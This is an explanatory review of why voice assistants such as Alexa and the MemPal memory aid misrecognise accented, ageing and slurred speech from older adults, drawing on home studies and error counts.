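# Speech recognition failures for accented and slurred speech in voice assistants used by older adults

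## How voice assistants process speech, and what accent, ageing and slurring change

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests or acts on them. The most familiar are Amazon's Alexa, which runs on its Echo smart speakers, and Apple's Siri, which runs on its phones, watches and speakers. People use them to set timers, play music, call relatives and switch lights on and off, without a keyboard and often without a screen.

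Voice assistants appeal to older adults largely because speaking a sentence avoids small print and touchscreens. *A Review of Challenges in Speech-based Conversational AI for Elderly Care* (Klaassen, van Dijk and Spruit, 2024) adds uses that interest health services: medication reminders, remote health monitoring, and conversation as a form of company, which might also reduce the load on carers. For many people with impaired movement, voice control is the most workable way to use digital technology, or the only one, according to *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026). The strokes and nerve diseases that weaken the hands often weaken the speech muscles too, so assistants may work worst for the people who need them most.

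### One command, stage by stage

Suppose someone in bed says "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light" to a speaker across the room. In the conventional design, which Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call a cascade in *Voice Agents*, separate programs handle the request one after another. Each works mainly with the output of the one before, so an early mistake can leave the light on.

The command begins with the wake word, which switches the assistant from standby to recording. Apple has described in detail how its devices detect "Siri" and "Hey Siri". A small program runs continuously on the device and compares each short slice of sound with 21 fragments of the trigger phrases, three for each of seven speech sounds, and with silence and background noise. A second program combines these comparisons into one score. Only clips that score high enough go on to a larger, more accurate model. On personal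 devices such as phones, another check compares the voice with phrases the owner recorded during set-up. A final check on the whole request can still cancel the activation.

These layers are meant to prevent false triggers, such as when the owner says "seriously" or a visitor says "cereal". Any filter strict enough to do that will also reject some genuine attempts, most likely from people whose speech sounds are far from the stored fragments or whose voice has changed since set-up, for instance after a stroke. When the device misses a wake word, it stays silent, so the person cannot tell whether the problem is their voice, the distance, the plug or the Wi-Fi.

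If the device detects the wake word, it records the request and sends it to the company's servers, as Amazon describes in *Wake Alexa up and start a chat with her*. The system must then work out when the request has ended, a step called end-of-speech detection. The simplest method is to time the silence. *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, OpenAI's guide for developers who build on its live voice models, gives an example configuration that ends the speaker's turn after half a second of silence. Developers can change that duration, as well as how loud a sound must be to count as speech. *Class RealtimeSession.TurnDetection*, the reference page for one of OpenAI's programming libraries, warns that with shorter silence settings the model "may jump in on short pauses from the user".

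More elaborate detectors also use the sound of the voice and the words spoken so far. *Alexa scientists address challenges of end-pointing* (Amazon Science, 2018) describes one with three inputs. The first comes from a model that takes in about 25 milliseconds of audio at a time and estimates the probability that the request is complete, from cues that may include speaking rate, pitch and vowel length. A second model makes the same estimate from the partial transcript, since a request that stops at "play music by" is probably unfinished. The third input is how long the recogniser has gone without meaningful sound. A final model uses all three to decide whether to answer or wait.

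The end-of-speech detector can fire too early or too late. If a person pauses after "turn off the" to find the word "bedroom", a detector that fires too early cuts off the rest of the sentence, and the assistant talks over them with a question or an apology. Background noise, such as a television, can make the detector fire too late, so the assistant seems to have frozen.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. An ASR system, or recogniser, learns from many hours of recordings which sounds go with which words and which words tend to follow one another, then outputs the word sequence that best fits both. When it makes a mistake, the assistant often responds sensibly to a different request, for example by confirming that a lamp is on when the user asked to turn it off. Without a screen, the user can't see the transcript and has to guess which word was misrecognised.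 The most misleading error is the hallucination, fluent text that the speaker never said. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains how cut-off audio produces hallucinations. A recogniser that has learned from complete sentences tends to complete the fragment too, which can change what the software does, for example by turning "delete" into "delete all".

Intent recognition then uses the words to work out what the user wants, here an instruction (switch off) and a target (the bedroom light). This step can fail even when the transcript is perfect. If a user says "Alexa, it's too bright in here to sleep", the assistant may only apologise, because older systems rely on particular phrasings. Klaassen and colleagues list overlong requests and forgotten key words among the difficulties older users have.

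Large language models (LLMs), which learn to interpret and write language from large amounts of text, have made this stage less rigid. Amazon uses them to interpret requests and to call up services and devices in Alexa+, the version of its assistant introduced in February 2025. According to Amazon's help page *Conversations with Alexa+*, users can now also follow up without repeating the wake word, and Alexa asks a question when a request is unclear. A question is better than a wrong action, but the person then has to say another intelligible sentence.

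Finally, the assistant sends an instruction to the lamp, which may be unplugged, offline or registered under another name. Xu and colleagues separate three steps that designers often treat as one: selecting the right tool, using it, and checking that it did what the user wanted. An assistant that says "OK" while the lamp stays on has failed to check the result. Someone with a poor memory may reasonably conclude that they gave the command wrongly, or wonder whether they gave it at all.

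Some newer assistants skip much of this chain by using a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio without a written transcript in between. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI announced in *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), is a current example. OpenAI, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says New Speech-to-Speech Model Designed for Customer Support*, says a single model answers faster and keeps nuances of the voice that are lost in text.

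It is uncertain how much speech-to-speech models help a speaker with an unusual voice. The model still has to learn from recordings which sounds mean what, and it still needs a signal that the speaker has finished. OpenAI's speech-to-speech sessions use a silence timer for this by default. It is also unclear how much these models differ internally from a speech recogniser chained to a language model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two of them with chains built on the same language models. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its chain, but Qwen2-Audio did not. Xu and colleagues note that integration also makes faults harder to trace. A carer who wants to know why the assistant turned on a light may have no transcript to read.

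### Counting recognition errors

The standard measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). A person writes down what the speaker really said. A program lines up the recogniser's text with that reference, counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), and divides the total by the number of words spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

A lower WER is better, but the rate counts every word error equally, whatever its effect on meaning. "Alexa, turn off the bedroom light" has six words. If the recogniser outputs "turn on" for "turn off", that one substitution gives a WER of 1/6, or about 17%, and the assistant does the opposite of what the user asked. If it drops "the", that one deletion also gives a WER of 17%, but the light still goes off. Alsayegh and Masood make the same point, noting that "medication" in place of "medicine" raises the WER exactly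 as much as "medication" in place of "celebration". The rate can also pass 100%, because nothing limits the number of insertions. A user who says "stop" and gets the transcript "stop the music now" has a WER of 300%.

The character error rate (CER) applies the formula to characters, which suits languages such as Chinese and Japanese that are written without spaces between words. It is no better at reflecting meaning. In the 27-letter light command, turning "off" into "on" takes two changes, for a CER of 7%, while losing "the" takes three, for 11%, so the harmless error gets the worse score. Some researchers therefore also score how close two texts are in meaning.

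An average WER also doesn't show how errors are distributed across commands. A WER of 17% over six such commands could mean one wrong word in every command, or five perfect transcripts and one that is entirely wrong. Tests of recognisers usually start from complete recordings, so they don't count missed wake words or sentences that the assistant cut short, although these are failures to the user too.

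### Accents, dialects, ageing voices and impaired speech

Everyone has an accent, which is a way of pronouncing a language that is typical of a region, a community or a first language. An accent is not a disorder, and insurers do not pay for help in changing it for that reason, according to *Accent Modification*, a page from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA). Accents in a second language follow a pattern. Speakers at first replace sounds that their own language lacks with the closest ones it has, and carry over its pronunciation rules (Gurevich and Bugel, 2020). Korean has one consonant where English has both "l" and "r", so a Korean speaker's "light" may sound close to "right".

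A dialect is a variety of a language with its own grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Dialects follow consistent rules, according to ASHA's *American English Dialects*, and their speakers are not making mistakes. Haverford College's *Glossary* gives the example of a fizzy drink, which is "pop" to someone from the American Midwest and "soda" to someone on the west coast. It also gives a grammatical example, the "habitual be" of African American English, which shows that an action happens regularly.

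*Presbylarynx Revisited* (Dursun, Altuntaş and colleagues, 2026) describes the ageing voice, or presbyphonia, as breathy, quieter, less steady and quick to tire. The vocal folds become thinner and bowed, and air leaks between them if they no longer close completely. Many older voices are also hoarser, and speech slows. But many people with visibly aged vocal folds have no trouble speaking, and estimates of how many older adults have a voice disorder of any kind range from about 5% to nearly 30%.

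Dysarthria is slurred, weak or imprecise speech caused by damage to the nerves or muscles that control speaking, though the person still knows which words they want to say. Its main causes in later life include stroke, Parkinson's disease, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which progressively destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. ASHA's *Dysarthria in Adults* puts the prevalence of dysarthria at 22% to 58% among people with an acute stroke and 44% to 88% among people with Parkinson's disease. Consonants become less distinct, vowels are distorted, the voice gets quieter towards the end of a phrase, and speech may come in short rushes with pauses in unusual places.

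Aphasia is difficulty finding words, building sentences or understanding them, even when the mouth and tongue move normally. It results from damage to the brain's language areas, most often from a stroke. Clinicians can use writing to tell aphasia from dysarthria. Someone with only dysarthria and a working hand can write "turn off the bedroom light" correctly, whereas aphasia usually impairs writing too.

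Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline in memory or thinking that leaves a person mostly independent in daily life. Dementia is a decline severe enough to interfere with daily life, and Alzheimer's disease is its most common cause. In the early stages of Alzheimer's, speech sounds often stay clear, but the flow of speech changes more. People pause longer and more often while searching for a word, say "thing" in place of a name, repeat phrases, and may lose track of a sentence before finishing it. Acoustic measurements can also detect differences in the voice.

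The light command might come out as follows. The wordings are illustrations, not transcripts, and the last column gives the stage most likely to fail.

| Speaker | The command | Stage most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Korean accent | "Alexa, turn off the bedroom right" | Recognition |
| Dialect of the southern United States | "Alexa, cut off the bedroom light" | Intent recognition |
| Ageing voice | The standard words, faint and breathy | Wake word |
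| Dysarthria | "A'essa, tur' o' the be'room ligh'" | Wake word and recognition |
| Aphasia | "Alexa, turn off the bedroom... chair... no, the..." | Intent recognition |
| Dementia | "Alexa, turn off the... the thing... in where I sleep" | End-of-speech detection |

Speakers often belong in several rows. A woman who learned English in her thirties and has a stroke at 78 may have an accent, an ageing voice, and both dysarthria and aphasia from the stroke. Florida Health Finder's *Dysarthria* lists dementia among the causes of slurred speech. In one rarer dementia, the nonfluent form of primary progressive aphasia, language declines first, and ASHA estimates that roughly 18% to 60% of patients also have dysarthria. Test sets tend to separate these conditions. For their recordings of older Chinese and English speakers, Tay and colleagues selected samples by hand so that age, not dialect, was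 the dominant feature. That is the right way to isolate a cause, but it excludes many people who own smart speakers.

### Why unfamiliar speech goes wrong

Tay and colleagues observe that most of the recordings developers use to train and test recognisers come from working-age adults who speak fairly standard varieties of their language. A recogniser learns the pattern of each word from those voices. How much accuracy falls for other speakers varies considerably between systems and groups, but the same general mechanisms apply.

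An accent consistently shifts sounds away from the patterns a recogniser has learned. The rest of the sentence often helps identify the word. For example, "bedroom light" is a far more likely phrase than "bedroom right", so a recogniser that weighs both sound and context may still choose correctly. Context helps much less with one-word commands, or with the name of a grandson or a medicine, where no sequence of words is much more likely than another.

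Slurring is worse because it removes information. "Off" and "on" differ mainly in their final consonant. If a speaker with dysarthria blurs that consonant, the two words sound nearly the same, and context does not help because people ask for lights to go on about as often as off. The recogniser will still output one of them. A language model further down the chain cannot easily correct a wrong choice, because "turn on the bedroom light" is a plausible request even when the speaker said "off".

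Parts of a faint voice are lost in the room, before any software processes it. The "f" in "off" is among the quietest sounds in English, and a fan can drown it out when the speaker is in bed several metres from the device. If the whole voice is quieter than the system's loudness threshold, the system treats it as silence. Raising the threshold helps in noisy rooms but makes the system miss quiet speakers.

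Pauses cause errors when the assistant decides whether the speaker has finished. A detector that waits half a second will cut off anyone who needs a full second to find a word or draw breath. More sophisticated detectors also use cues such as speech rate, pitch and vowel length, or the words spoken so far. Amazon, in its first preview of the LLM-based Alexa, promised a recogniser that adjusts to natural pauses and hesitation. But these cues are least reliable for the speakers who most need them, because dysarthria changes rate, pitch and vowel length, and a model that judges from the words so far depends on an accurate transcript. After the speaker is cut off, the recogniser may fill in a plausible ending, and the assistant then answers a request that is partly invented.

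People who live with someone whose speech has changed usually understand them better than a voice assistant does. ASHA distinguishes intelligibility, how much of the speech signal a listener can make out, from comprehensibility, how much the listener understands with the help of the topic, gestures and the speaker's face. A husband who sees his wife look at the lamp can understand her request from very few words. A smart speaker without a camera has only the sound, and one person's speech can vary with tiredness, time of day and the timing of medication, which clinicians ask about when assessing dysarthria. A command that works in the morning may therefore fail at bedtime.

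## A wearable memory assistant tested in fifteen homes

MemPal is a wearable memory assistant from the MIT Media Lab with a microphone and a camera. The camera tracks where the user puts things down, so that someone who has lost their keys can ask aloud where they are. The camera does not help the software understand speech. *MemPal* (Maniar, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the device and a test with 15 older adults, each in their own home.

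The researchers began by talking to neurologists, a speech pathologist, carers and people with memory loss, and lost objects came up repeatedly. One carer described a mother-in-law who was always missing her purse, was sure someone had stolen it and would ransack her room all night, when it was in the closet. Some of the people who later tested the device had milder forms of this problem. Rochelle, a 78-year-old who lives alone, said she often forgot her cane and keys on her way out, according to MIT Media Lab's *AI Assistive Technology Offers Potential to Support Older Adults with Independent Living*.

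### From "Pal" to an answer

The prototype is an iPhone on a neck mount, tilted down towards the wearer's hands, with a very wide-angle lens. A bone-conduction headset, which doesn't get in the way of a hearing aid, holds the microphone and speaker. To set it up, the wearer walks through the home for up to five minutes, filming each room and saying its name. The software compares new images with this footage to estimate which room the wearer is in.

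Whenever the camera picks up a hand, the software tiles nine successive frames into one image and sends it to GPT-4V, a vision-language model (a model that takes in pictures as well as text). The model writes a line or two naming the object in the hand, the activity and the surroundings. These entries form a diary that serves as MemPal's memory. One entry from a participant's home described the person placing a ring on a wooden jewellery box in the bedroom, with a figurine on the left and a mirror in the centre. Maniar and colleagues chose to store text instead of images partly for privacy. MemPal also uses the diary to give spoken safety reminders, for instance about the stove.

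When that participant wanted the ring back, the question passed through these steps:

1. The headset picked up the speech, and a commercial recogniser from the company Deepgram turned it into text: "hi pal where is my ring".
2. The software found the wake word, "Pal", in the text.
3. A large language model, GPT-3.5, sorted the question into one of five categories (objects, past, future, follow-up or none) and extracted the object, "ring".
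4. The software searched the diary for "ring" and took the most recent entry. When it finds no exact match, it retrieves the ten entries closest in meaning and has a language model work out an answer from those.
5. The headset spoke the answer: the ring was last seen in the bedroom, near the figurine and the mirror.

If MemPal can't locate the object, it replies "I'm not sure". Across 204 interactions in the study, answers began an average of 2.2 seconds after the question.

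Steps 1 and 2 are reversed in Apple's design, where a small program listens for the sound of the wake word before any transcription. Searching the transcript lets people put the name anywhere in the sentence, as in "I can't find my keys, Pal", so they needn't remember to say it first. But the recogniser then has to get one short syllable right with little help from context. If it writes "how" or "pow" instead, the assistant doesn't process the question.

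An error in the object's name could instead bring back the location of the wrong object. The objects in the study included both a pair of glasses and a magnifying glass, so if the assistant recognized a slurred "glasses" as "glass", it could give the magnifying glass's location in a fluent sentence.

### Looking for twenty objects

The participants were 62 to 96 years old. Eight had normal cognition, four had noticed a decline in their own memory, and three had mild cognitive impairment. None had a dementia diagnosis. Each person put on the camera and placed 20 everyday objects, including keys, a wallet, a ring and medication, around the home, hiding half and leaving half in view. About 40 minutes later, a researcher named the objects one at a time and gave the participant up to three minutes to find each.

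Each participant searched for six or seven objects under each of three conditions, in an order that varied between people. In one condition they had no aid, in another they asked MemPal and heard its answer, and in the third they looked at a laptop showing a labelled picture of each object where the camera last recorded it. The picture condition adapts *GO-Finder* (Yagi, Nishiyasu and colleagues, 2021), an object finder whose neck-worn camera collects pictures of whatever the wearer handles. GO-Finder's users found lost objects with less mental effort, but they were all between 18 and 28.

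| | No aid | Spoken answers | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found | 81% | 97% | 95% |
| Rooms searched per object | 1.93 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Difficulty of recalling the place (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Objects found, p-value against no aid, wrong answers excluded | | .015 | .087 |
| Objects found, p-value against no aid, all trials included | | .054 | .02 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the aid had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below .05. The first two rows of the table leave out the many trials in which MemPal's information was wrong. MemPal was correct in 66 of 92 spoken answers (72%) and 28 of 53 pictures (53%). The main cause of the errors was that the vision model mistook one object for another.

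Maniar and colleagues excluded these trials because a wrong answer leaves the person with no aid, and they wanted to measure the effect of a correct one. That is a reasonable aim, but the exclusion favors the device. The objects that the camera missed or confused were probably often small or well hidden, which also makes them harder to find by eye. Removing them from the aided conditions but not the unaided one makes the comparison uneven.

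With all trials included, the gain from spoken answers was no longer significant (p = .054), while the gain from pictures remained significant (p = .02). Spoken answers may still have helped, since a p-value of .054 from 15 people is nearly the same evidence as one of .049, and spoken answers and pictures did not differ significantly in a direct comparison. Both aids still significantly reduced the number of rooms searched in this analysis, so MemPal's most dependable benefit was sending people to the right room.

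The vision errors are also the most dated part of the study. The diary entries that Maniar and colleagues print are from April 2024, and newer models would probably confuse fewer objects. The speech problems deserve separate attention, because a better diary doesn't help someone whose question the assistant fails to recognize.

### Getting the question through

Maniar and colleagues write that MemPal "struggled to adapt to various accents and slurred speech", which affected its ability to understand some users. The evidence behind the sentence comes from interviews and written comments. Five of the 15 participants appear there with complaints about speech recognition. Collecting their other results from elsewhere in the study gives this picture:

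| Participant | Age | Complaint | Correct answers | Usability score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 73 | Detection of "Pal" | 71% | 70 |
| 8 | 80 | Questions "taking multiple tries" | 67% | 85 |
| 9 | 70 | Detection of "Pal" | 83% | Declined |
| 11 | 96 | Trouble with "poor pronunciation" | 67% | 40 |
| 13 | 87 | Detection of "Pal" | 33% | Declined |

The five were 81 years old on average, compared with 72 for the other ten. With so few people, the difference may be due to chance, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of an ageing voice from those of accent, hearing or unfamiliarity with the device.

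MemPal's mean score was 69 on a standard usability questionnaire, on which the average product gets about 68. But three people declined to fill it in because they thought the device was too early in development, and two of them had complained about the wake word. The lowest score came from the 96-year-old who mentioned pronunciation. So the average probably overstates how usable MemPal was for people whose speech it had trouble recognizing, although Participant 8, who needed several tries, still gave it 85.

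Maniar and colleagues single out Participant 9 as someone with a declining voice or trouble with language, yet 83% of the answers this person received were correct. That figure doesn't measure how often the recogniser failed to understand the participant. The researchers sorted each response into four outcomes: correct, wrong room, wrong object, or no object in the diary. All four concern the camera and the diary, and none covers a question that the recogniser misheard or a "Pal" that it missed. A question that got through on the third attempt and brought a right answer would therefore count as correct.

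The study also gives no word error rate or count of repeated attempts, and it doesn't compare results by accent or speech impairment. Maniar and colleagues don't give participants' first languages or say whether anyone had dysarthria. All 15 were fluent or native speakers of English, so recognition failed for some people whom few would expect to have trouble making themselves understood. The study therefore can't show how MemPal would do with a speaker who learned English late and has a strong accent, or with someone whose speech is heavily slurred after a stroke. The remark about accents and slurred speech is best read as an observation by researchers who were in the room but didn't measure the size of the problem.

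People using MemPal did not report significantly less mental workload than people searching alone (51 against 56 on a 100-point scale). Maniar and colleagues suspect that speech recognition problems are part of the reason.

### What a failed question costs

When a voice assistant fails to turn on a lamp, the user can walk to the switch. Someone who asks MemPal where their keys are has usually forgotten, so if the question fails, they must ask again or search the house.

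Repeating a request also takes memory. In *Investigating the Accessibility of Voice Assistants With Impaired Users*, Masina, Orso and colleagues (2020) had 16 disabled adults operate a Google Home speaker. They note that a user has to remember the keywords and their order, keep to the device's timing, and interpret its feedback. A general test of cognition and a speech therapist's rating of how well the person could repeat sentences were the best predictors of success. The participants were 22 to 51 years old, so the finding may not apply exactly to the people MemPal is for, but both abilities tend to decline in that group. MemPal users have less to remember than Google Home users because any phrasing will do, but they still have to recall the name "Pal".

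A wrong answer can be worse than no answer. In *REMORA*, which describes a later voice assistant that stores and retrieves details from conversations, Jawaid, Uddin and colleagues (2026) argue that a person who has forgotten something has no independent memory to check the answer against. Speech recognition makes wrong answers more likely. When they added increasing noise to recordings of people reading aloud, their recogniser's WER rose from 5.7% to 10.6%, but it put in wrong words and almost never dropped any, so the transcript still looked complete.

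Wrong answers about lost objects are less serious because users can check them. If MemPal sends someone to the kitchen and the keys aren't there, they know the answer was wrong, though they have wasted a trip and may now suspect that somebody moved the keys. Users can't check answers about past actions this way. One tester, Sharon, who has some memory decline herself and cares for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, was delighted at the idea of asking, "Hey Pal, did I make him dinner?" She wanted to use MemPal to settle arguments, but if it misheard her question, its answer could settle one the wrong way.

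### Pictures for people whose speech has changed

Maniar and colleagues suggest pictures for users with "vocal deterioration" or trouble with language, such as Participants 9 and 11, because pictures remove the need to ask a question aloud. Someone who can't say "magnifying glass" clearly, or can't think of the word, may still recognise the object in a photograph. Participant 7 remarked that you might forget the name of the object you are looking for. The experiment didn't test whether users could recall the name, because a researcher supplied it each time.

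The suggestion fits the results. Pictures did at least as well as spoken answers on every measure except the share of objects found, which was two percentage points lower, and they still outperformed no aid when wrong answers were included. But no one compared pictures with spoken answers among people with impaired speech, so the case for giving those users pictures rests on reasoning and a couple of individuals.

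Pictures also have drawbacks. The wide lens distorted the rooms, and one participant found the images hard to understand. Viewing them requires a screen within reach and good enough eyesight, and storing them gives up the privacy that a text diary was meant to protect. Several participants wanted both pictures and spoken answers. A picture can show exactly which drawer to open, while a spoken answer is quick and lets the person keep walking.

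By contrast, the 14 participants in *Smart Glasses for Older Adults With Cognitive Impairment* (Burch, Kim and colleagues, 2026) preferred audio to visual information. They lived in a Baltimore apartment building, all had memory complaints or cognitive impairment, and they tried three pairs of commercial smart glasses. The two findings are compatible, since a small display in front of the eye shows pictures less well than a laptop does. A person may also like hearing answers but still struggle to make their questions understood.

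Maniar and colleagues propose that later versions offer both pictures and spoken answers. They also propose exploring touch and silent speech, in which sensors detect words the user forms without voicing them. For people who have trouble speaking, they suggest that the assistant offer help without being asked when eye movements or bodily signals suggest confusion.

Others have since worked on wearable object finders. Meta's *Helping People With Memory Loss Find Their Way With AI Glasses* (2026) quotes veterans with memory loss who say the company's research glasses could help them remember where they left their keys or phone, but it gives no measurements. *ItemCompass* (Cheung, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on MemPal, using a camera in a pair of glasses and taking questions in English or Cantonese. The user presses a button in a phone app instead of saying a wake word, the step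 that three of MemPal's testers complained about, but the recogniser still has to understand the question. Cheung and colleagues report how far their position tracking drifts (0.40 metres on average) and how often their system recognises a toilet and stops recording (every time), but they give no figure for how often it understands the speaker.

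## Four weeks of recorded Alexa conversations in older adults' homes

Maniar and colleagues saw MemPal misunderstand people but did not count how often. Counting these errors requires a recording of what the person said, to compare with what the assistant did. Alexa's usage log is a poor substitute because the entry for a failed request may read only "Text not available" or "Unknown", a request that Alexa never picked up leaves no entry, and a wrong transcript looks like a right one. Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults’ Interactions with Voice Assistants*, avoided these problems by putting an audio recorder next to the smart speaker.

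Researchers installed Echo Dots, Amazon's small smart speakers, in 15 homes in the Baltimore area for four weeks. Nineteen people aged 66 to 94 lived in these homes, eleven alone and eight as couples. Ten had never used a voice assistant, and all 19 were fluent in English.

### What the recorder caught

A light sensor started the recorder when the Echo Dot woke and its ring turned blue. The recorder stopped ten seconds after the light went out, so it also caught what people said next, such as a second attempt, a correction or an insult. A red lamp showed when it was running, and anyone could stop it by pulling the plug.

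Mahmood and colleagues matched the recordings with Amazon's log and divided them into 2,552 exchanges, each made up of one request and Alexa's response. They labelled what had gone wrong in each exchange, if anything. Two researchers independently labelled about a tenth of the material and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The method still misses some failures, because the recorder doesn't start if someone says "Alexa" faintly from bed and the device doesn't wake. It could catch a missed wake word only in the seconds after an earlier exchange, while it was still running. The measured error rate is therefore a minimum, and it would be furthest below the true rate for people whose wake word often fails.

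The researchers also switched on two optional settings. Adaptive listening gives people longer to finish a request, and follow-up mode lets them ask another question without repeating "Alexa". Without adaptive listening, Alexa would probably have cut people off more often.

### Most errors came after a correct transcript

Alexa or the user made an error in 632 of the 2,552 exchanges, or 24.8%. All but 12 of these errors disrupted the conversation.

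| Error | Count | Share of all errors | Next try succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech errors, total | 154 | 24% | 31.8% |
| – Alexa did not hear the request | 69 | 11% | 36% |
| – Wrong transcript | 40 | 6% | 35% |
| – Alexa heard only part of the request | 29 | 5% | 28% |
| – Alexa woke when nobody had called it | 15 | 2% | 7% |
| – Alexa interrupted the user | 1 | 0.2% | 1 of 1 |
| Errors after a correct transcript, total | 406 | 64% | 20.4% |
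| – Alexa misread what the user wanted | 204 | 32% | 27% |
| – Alexa could not do what the user asked | 130 | 21% | 11% |
| – Alexa did not respond | 57 | 9% | 18% |
| – Unexplained system fault | 15 | 2% | 27% |
| User's own errors, total | 72 | 11% | 38.9% |
| – The user said "Alexis" | 49 | 8% | 31% |
| – The user did not finish the request | 23 | 4% | 57% |

Mishearing caused about one in four failures and affected 6% of all exchanges. If Alexa had heard every word correctly, the overall error rate would have fallen from 24.8% to about 19% at best. The drop would probably have been slightly smaller, because some of the requests it had misheard would then have failed at the next stage. For these speakers, better intent recognition would have prevented more failures than better speech recognition.

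The groups are less distinct than the table suggests. When a person pauses in mid-sentence, the request may be counted as unfinished by the user if they give up, or as only partly heard by Alexa if they carry on. People with dementia pause longer, so they presumably run into both problems more often. The boundary is also unclear for "Alexis", which differs from "Alexa" by one weak vowel and an "s". But even if all 72 of the users' own errors counted as speech errors, the total would be 226, or 36%.

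Many of these errors looked the same to users because Alexa usually stayed silent when it didn't hear a request, when it heard the request but did not respond, and when someone called it "Alexis". These three types made up 175 errors, more than a quarter of the total. The right remedy is to speak up in the first case, wait in the second, and correct the name in the third.

Most of the errors also came from a few homes. Participant 15, a 73-year-old woman who lived alone, accounts for 182 of the 632 errors, and four homes together account for 70%. Two homes had one error each. Some of this must reflect how much people talked to Alexa, so the shares in the table partly describe the habits of a few talkative users.

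### Speakers the counts leave out

The finding that mishearing is a minority problem applies to people whom Alexa should hear fairly well. Mahmood and colleagues describe their participants as predominantly healthy and without speech impairments. They did not code accent, so it is impossible to tell from their data whether the 40 wrong transcripts were more common with some accents than others. Fluency is a poor substitute for that coding, because a fluent speaker may have any accent. Three participants were African American and one was Asian, too few for a comparison by ethnicity, which the researchers did not make.

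Alexa has to recognise the words of a request before it can interpret them, so speech recognition errors would probably make up a larger share of failures among people with slurred speech or unfamiliar accents. Even if Alexa recognised their words correctly, these people would still face the later failures, such as misinterpreted requests, that fluent speakers already face.

*I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone* (Tang, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on accent and slurring, but no counts. The researchers gave Echo Dots to 13 older adults who lived alone in the American Midwest and interviewed them after eight weeks. Participants had to phrase commands very exactly, and accents, slurred words or an unexpected term could cause a misunderstanding. Seven of the 13 described trouble after small slips in pronunciation or wording. When one woman asked how to spell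 "puree", Alexa spelled "parade". But all 13 were white, proficient in English and without significant cognitive impairment, and the interviews don't separate the effects of accent, slurring and poor word choice.

### Reminders that would not stop

Of the 251 exchanges about reminders, Mahmood and colleagues counted 49% as successes, 35% (88) as failures, and the rest, about a sixth, as neither. By comparison, 90% of timer requests succeeded.

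Most of the failures came from the participants' wording rather than from speech recognition. In 69 of the 88, the participant was trying to stop a reminder that was already ringing. People said "Thank you" or "I got it", as they would to a person who had reminded them of something, but Alexa required a word such as "stop" or "cancel". When Participant 15 told it that she had taken her medicine, it replied that it didn't know that. She repeated herself and got the same result, then tried "Cancel medicine", and Alexa asked for the date or time of the event she wanted to delete. Only "Cancel the alert" ended the ringing. Since she set a medication reminder almost every day, her reminders may well make up much of the total.

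One of Tang and colleagues' participants had the opposite problem. She said "cancel the alarm" to silence her recurring alarm for the day, and found that this deleted it altogether. For someone who depends on the alarm to take a tablet, deleting it is worse than failing to stop it, because people at least notice an alarm that keeps ringing.

Some reminders went off with no indication of what they were for. Participants in Baltimore asked aloud, "What am I supposed to do?" In the Midwest, a woman who had set an appointment reminder got the alert without the name or purpose. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that the assistant ask for this detail when the user sets the reminder. This is sensible, but it adds another spoken answer that the recogniser has to get right.

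### Failed repairs and chains of errors

Participant 2, a 66-year-old man in assisted living, asked Alexa about Joe Biden's roots and learned that they were in Ireland. Alexa did not pick up his follow-up question about Biden's mother and father. When he then asked about "Joe Biden's family, his parents", the recogniser transcribed the name as "virus", and Alexa read out a description of the Mayaro virus. He told it that it had done "a really good job at answering a question I did not ask you", but Alexa did not pick up that remark either.

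His next attempt produced a list of Biden's children and the name of one parent. When he asked whether the mother was a single mother, the recogniser transcribed "so" as "show", and Alexa gave a dictionary definition of "single mother". He eventually got the father's name, but when he asked about the father's education, Alexa told him where the son had studied. When he asked about the father's background, it said it didn't know.

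The "virus" transcript has one substitution and one deletion in nine words, a word error rate of 22%, which is not especially high. It caused so much trouble because Alexa interpreted the sentence without using what had been said before. The conversation had been about Biden from the start, and a human listener would have used that to correct the mishearing. A better recogniser could have prevented this mistake and the later one over "show", but not the confusion of father and son.

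Failed attempts to repair an earlier error made up 286 of the 632 errors (45%). Counting each initial failed request and its retries as one problem leaves 346 problems. People let 108 of these go without trying again. They retried the other 238, and the first retry worked for 107 (45%). When it failed, they gave up on 43 and tried a second time on 88, and the second retry worked for 26 (30%). People eventually got what they wanted in 160 of the 346 cases (46%).

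The success rates in the table look lower than this because each failed retry counts as a separate error, but they are still useful for comparing types of error. The next try fixed 31.8% of speech errors but only 20.4% of errors that occurred despite a correct transcript. Repeating the words gives the recogniser a fresh recording, whereas a request that Alexa can't carry out fails the same way each time. This advantage may not extend to someone with dysarthria, whose second attempt may be no clearer and who may be more tired by then.

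Errors did not fall steadily with practice over the four weeks. The weekly error rate dropped from 26.5% to 21.7%, rose to 26.6% when the researchers introduced a new feature, then fell to 21.5%. The share of speech errors fixed on the next try ranged from 19% to 56%, but the highest figure is based on only 18 errors. Alexa use also fell, from about 920 exchanges in the first week to about 370 in the last.

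That seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues, who found that after eight weeks 11 of 13 participants said they were totally comfortable with the device or had come to rely on it. But people can gain confidence by settling on the requests that work. *Exploring integration and use of voice assistants with older adults over time* (Grigorovich, Harris and colleagues, 2026) describes older adults adapting in this way. They concentrated on features they liked, such as music, and learned one feature at a time through trial and error. Someone who has learned to ask only for music and the weather may be satisfied with the device even if new requests fail.

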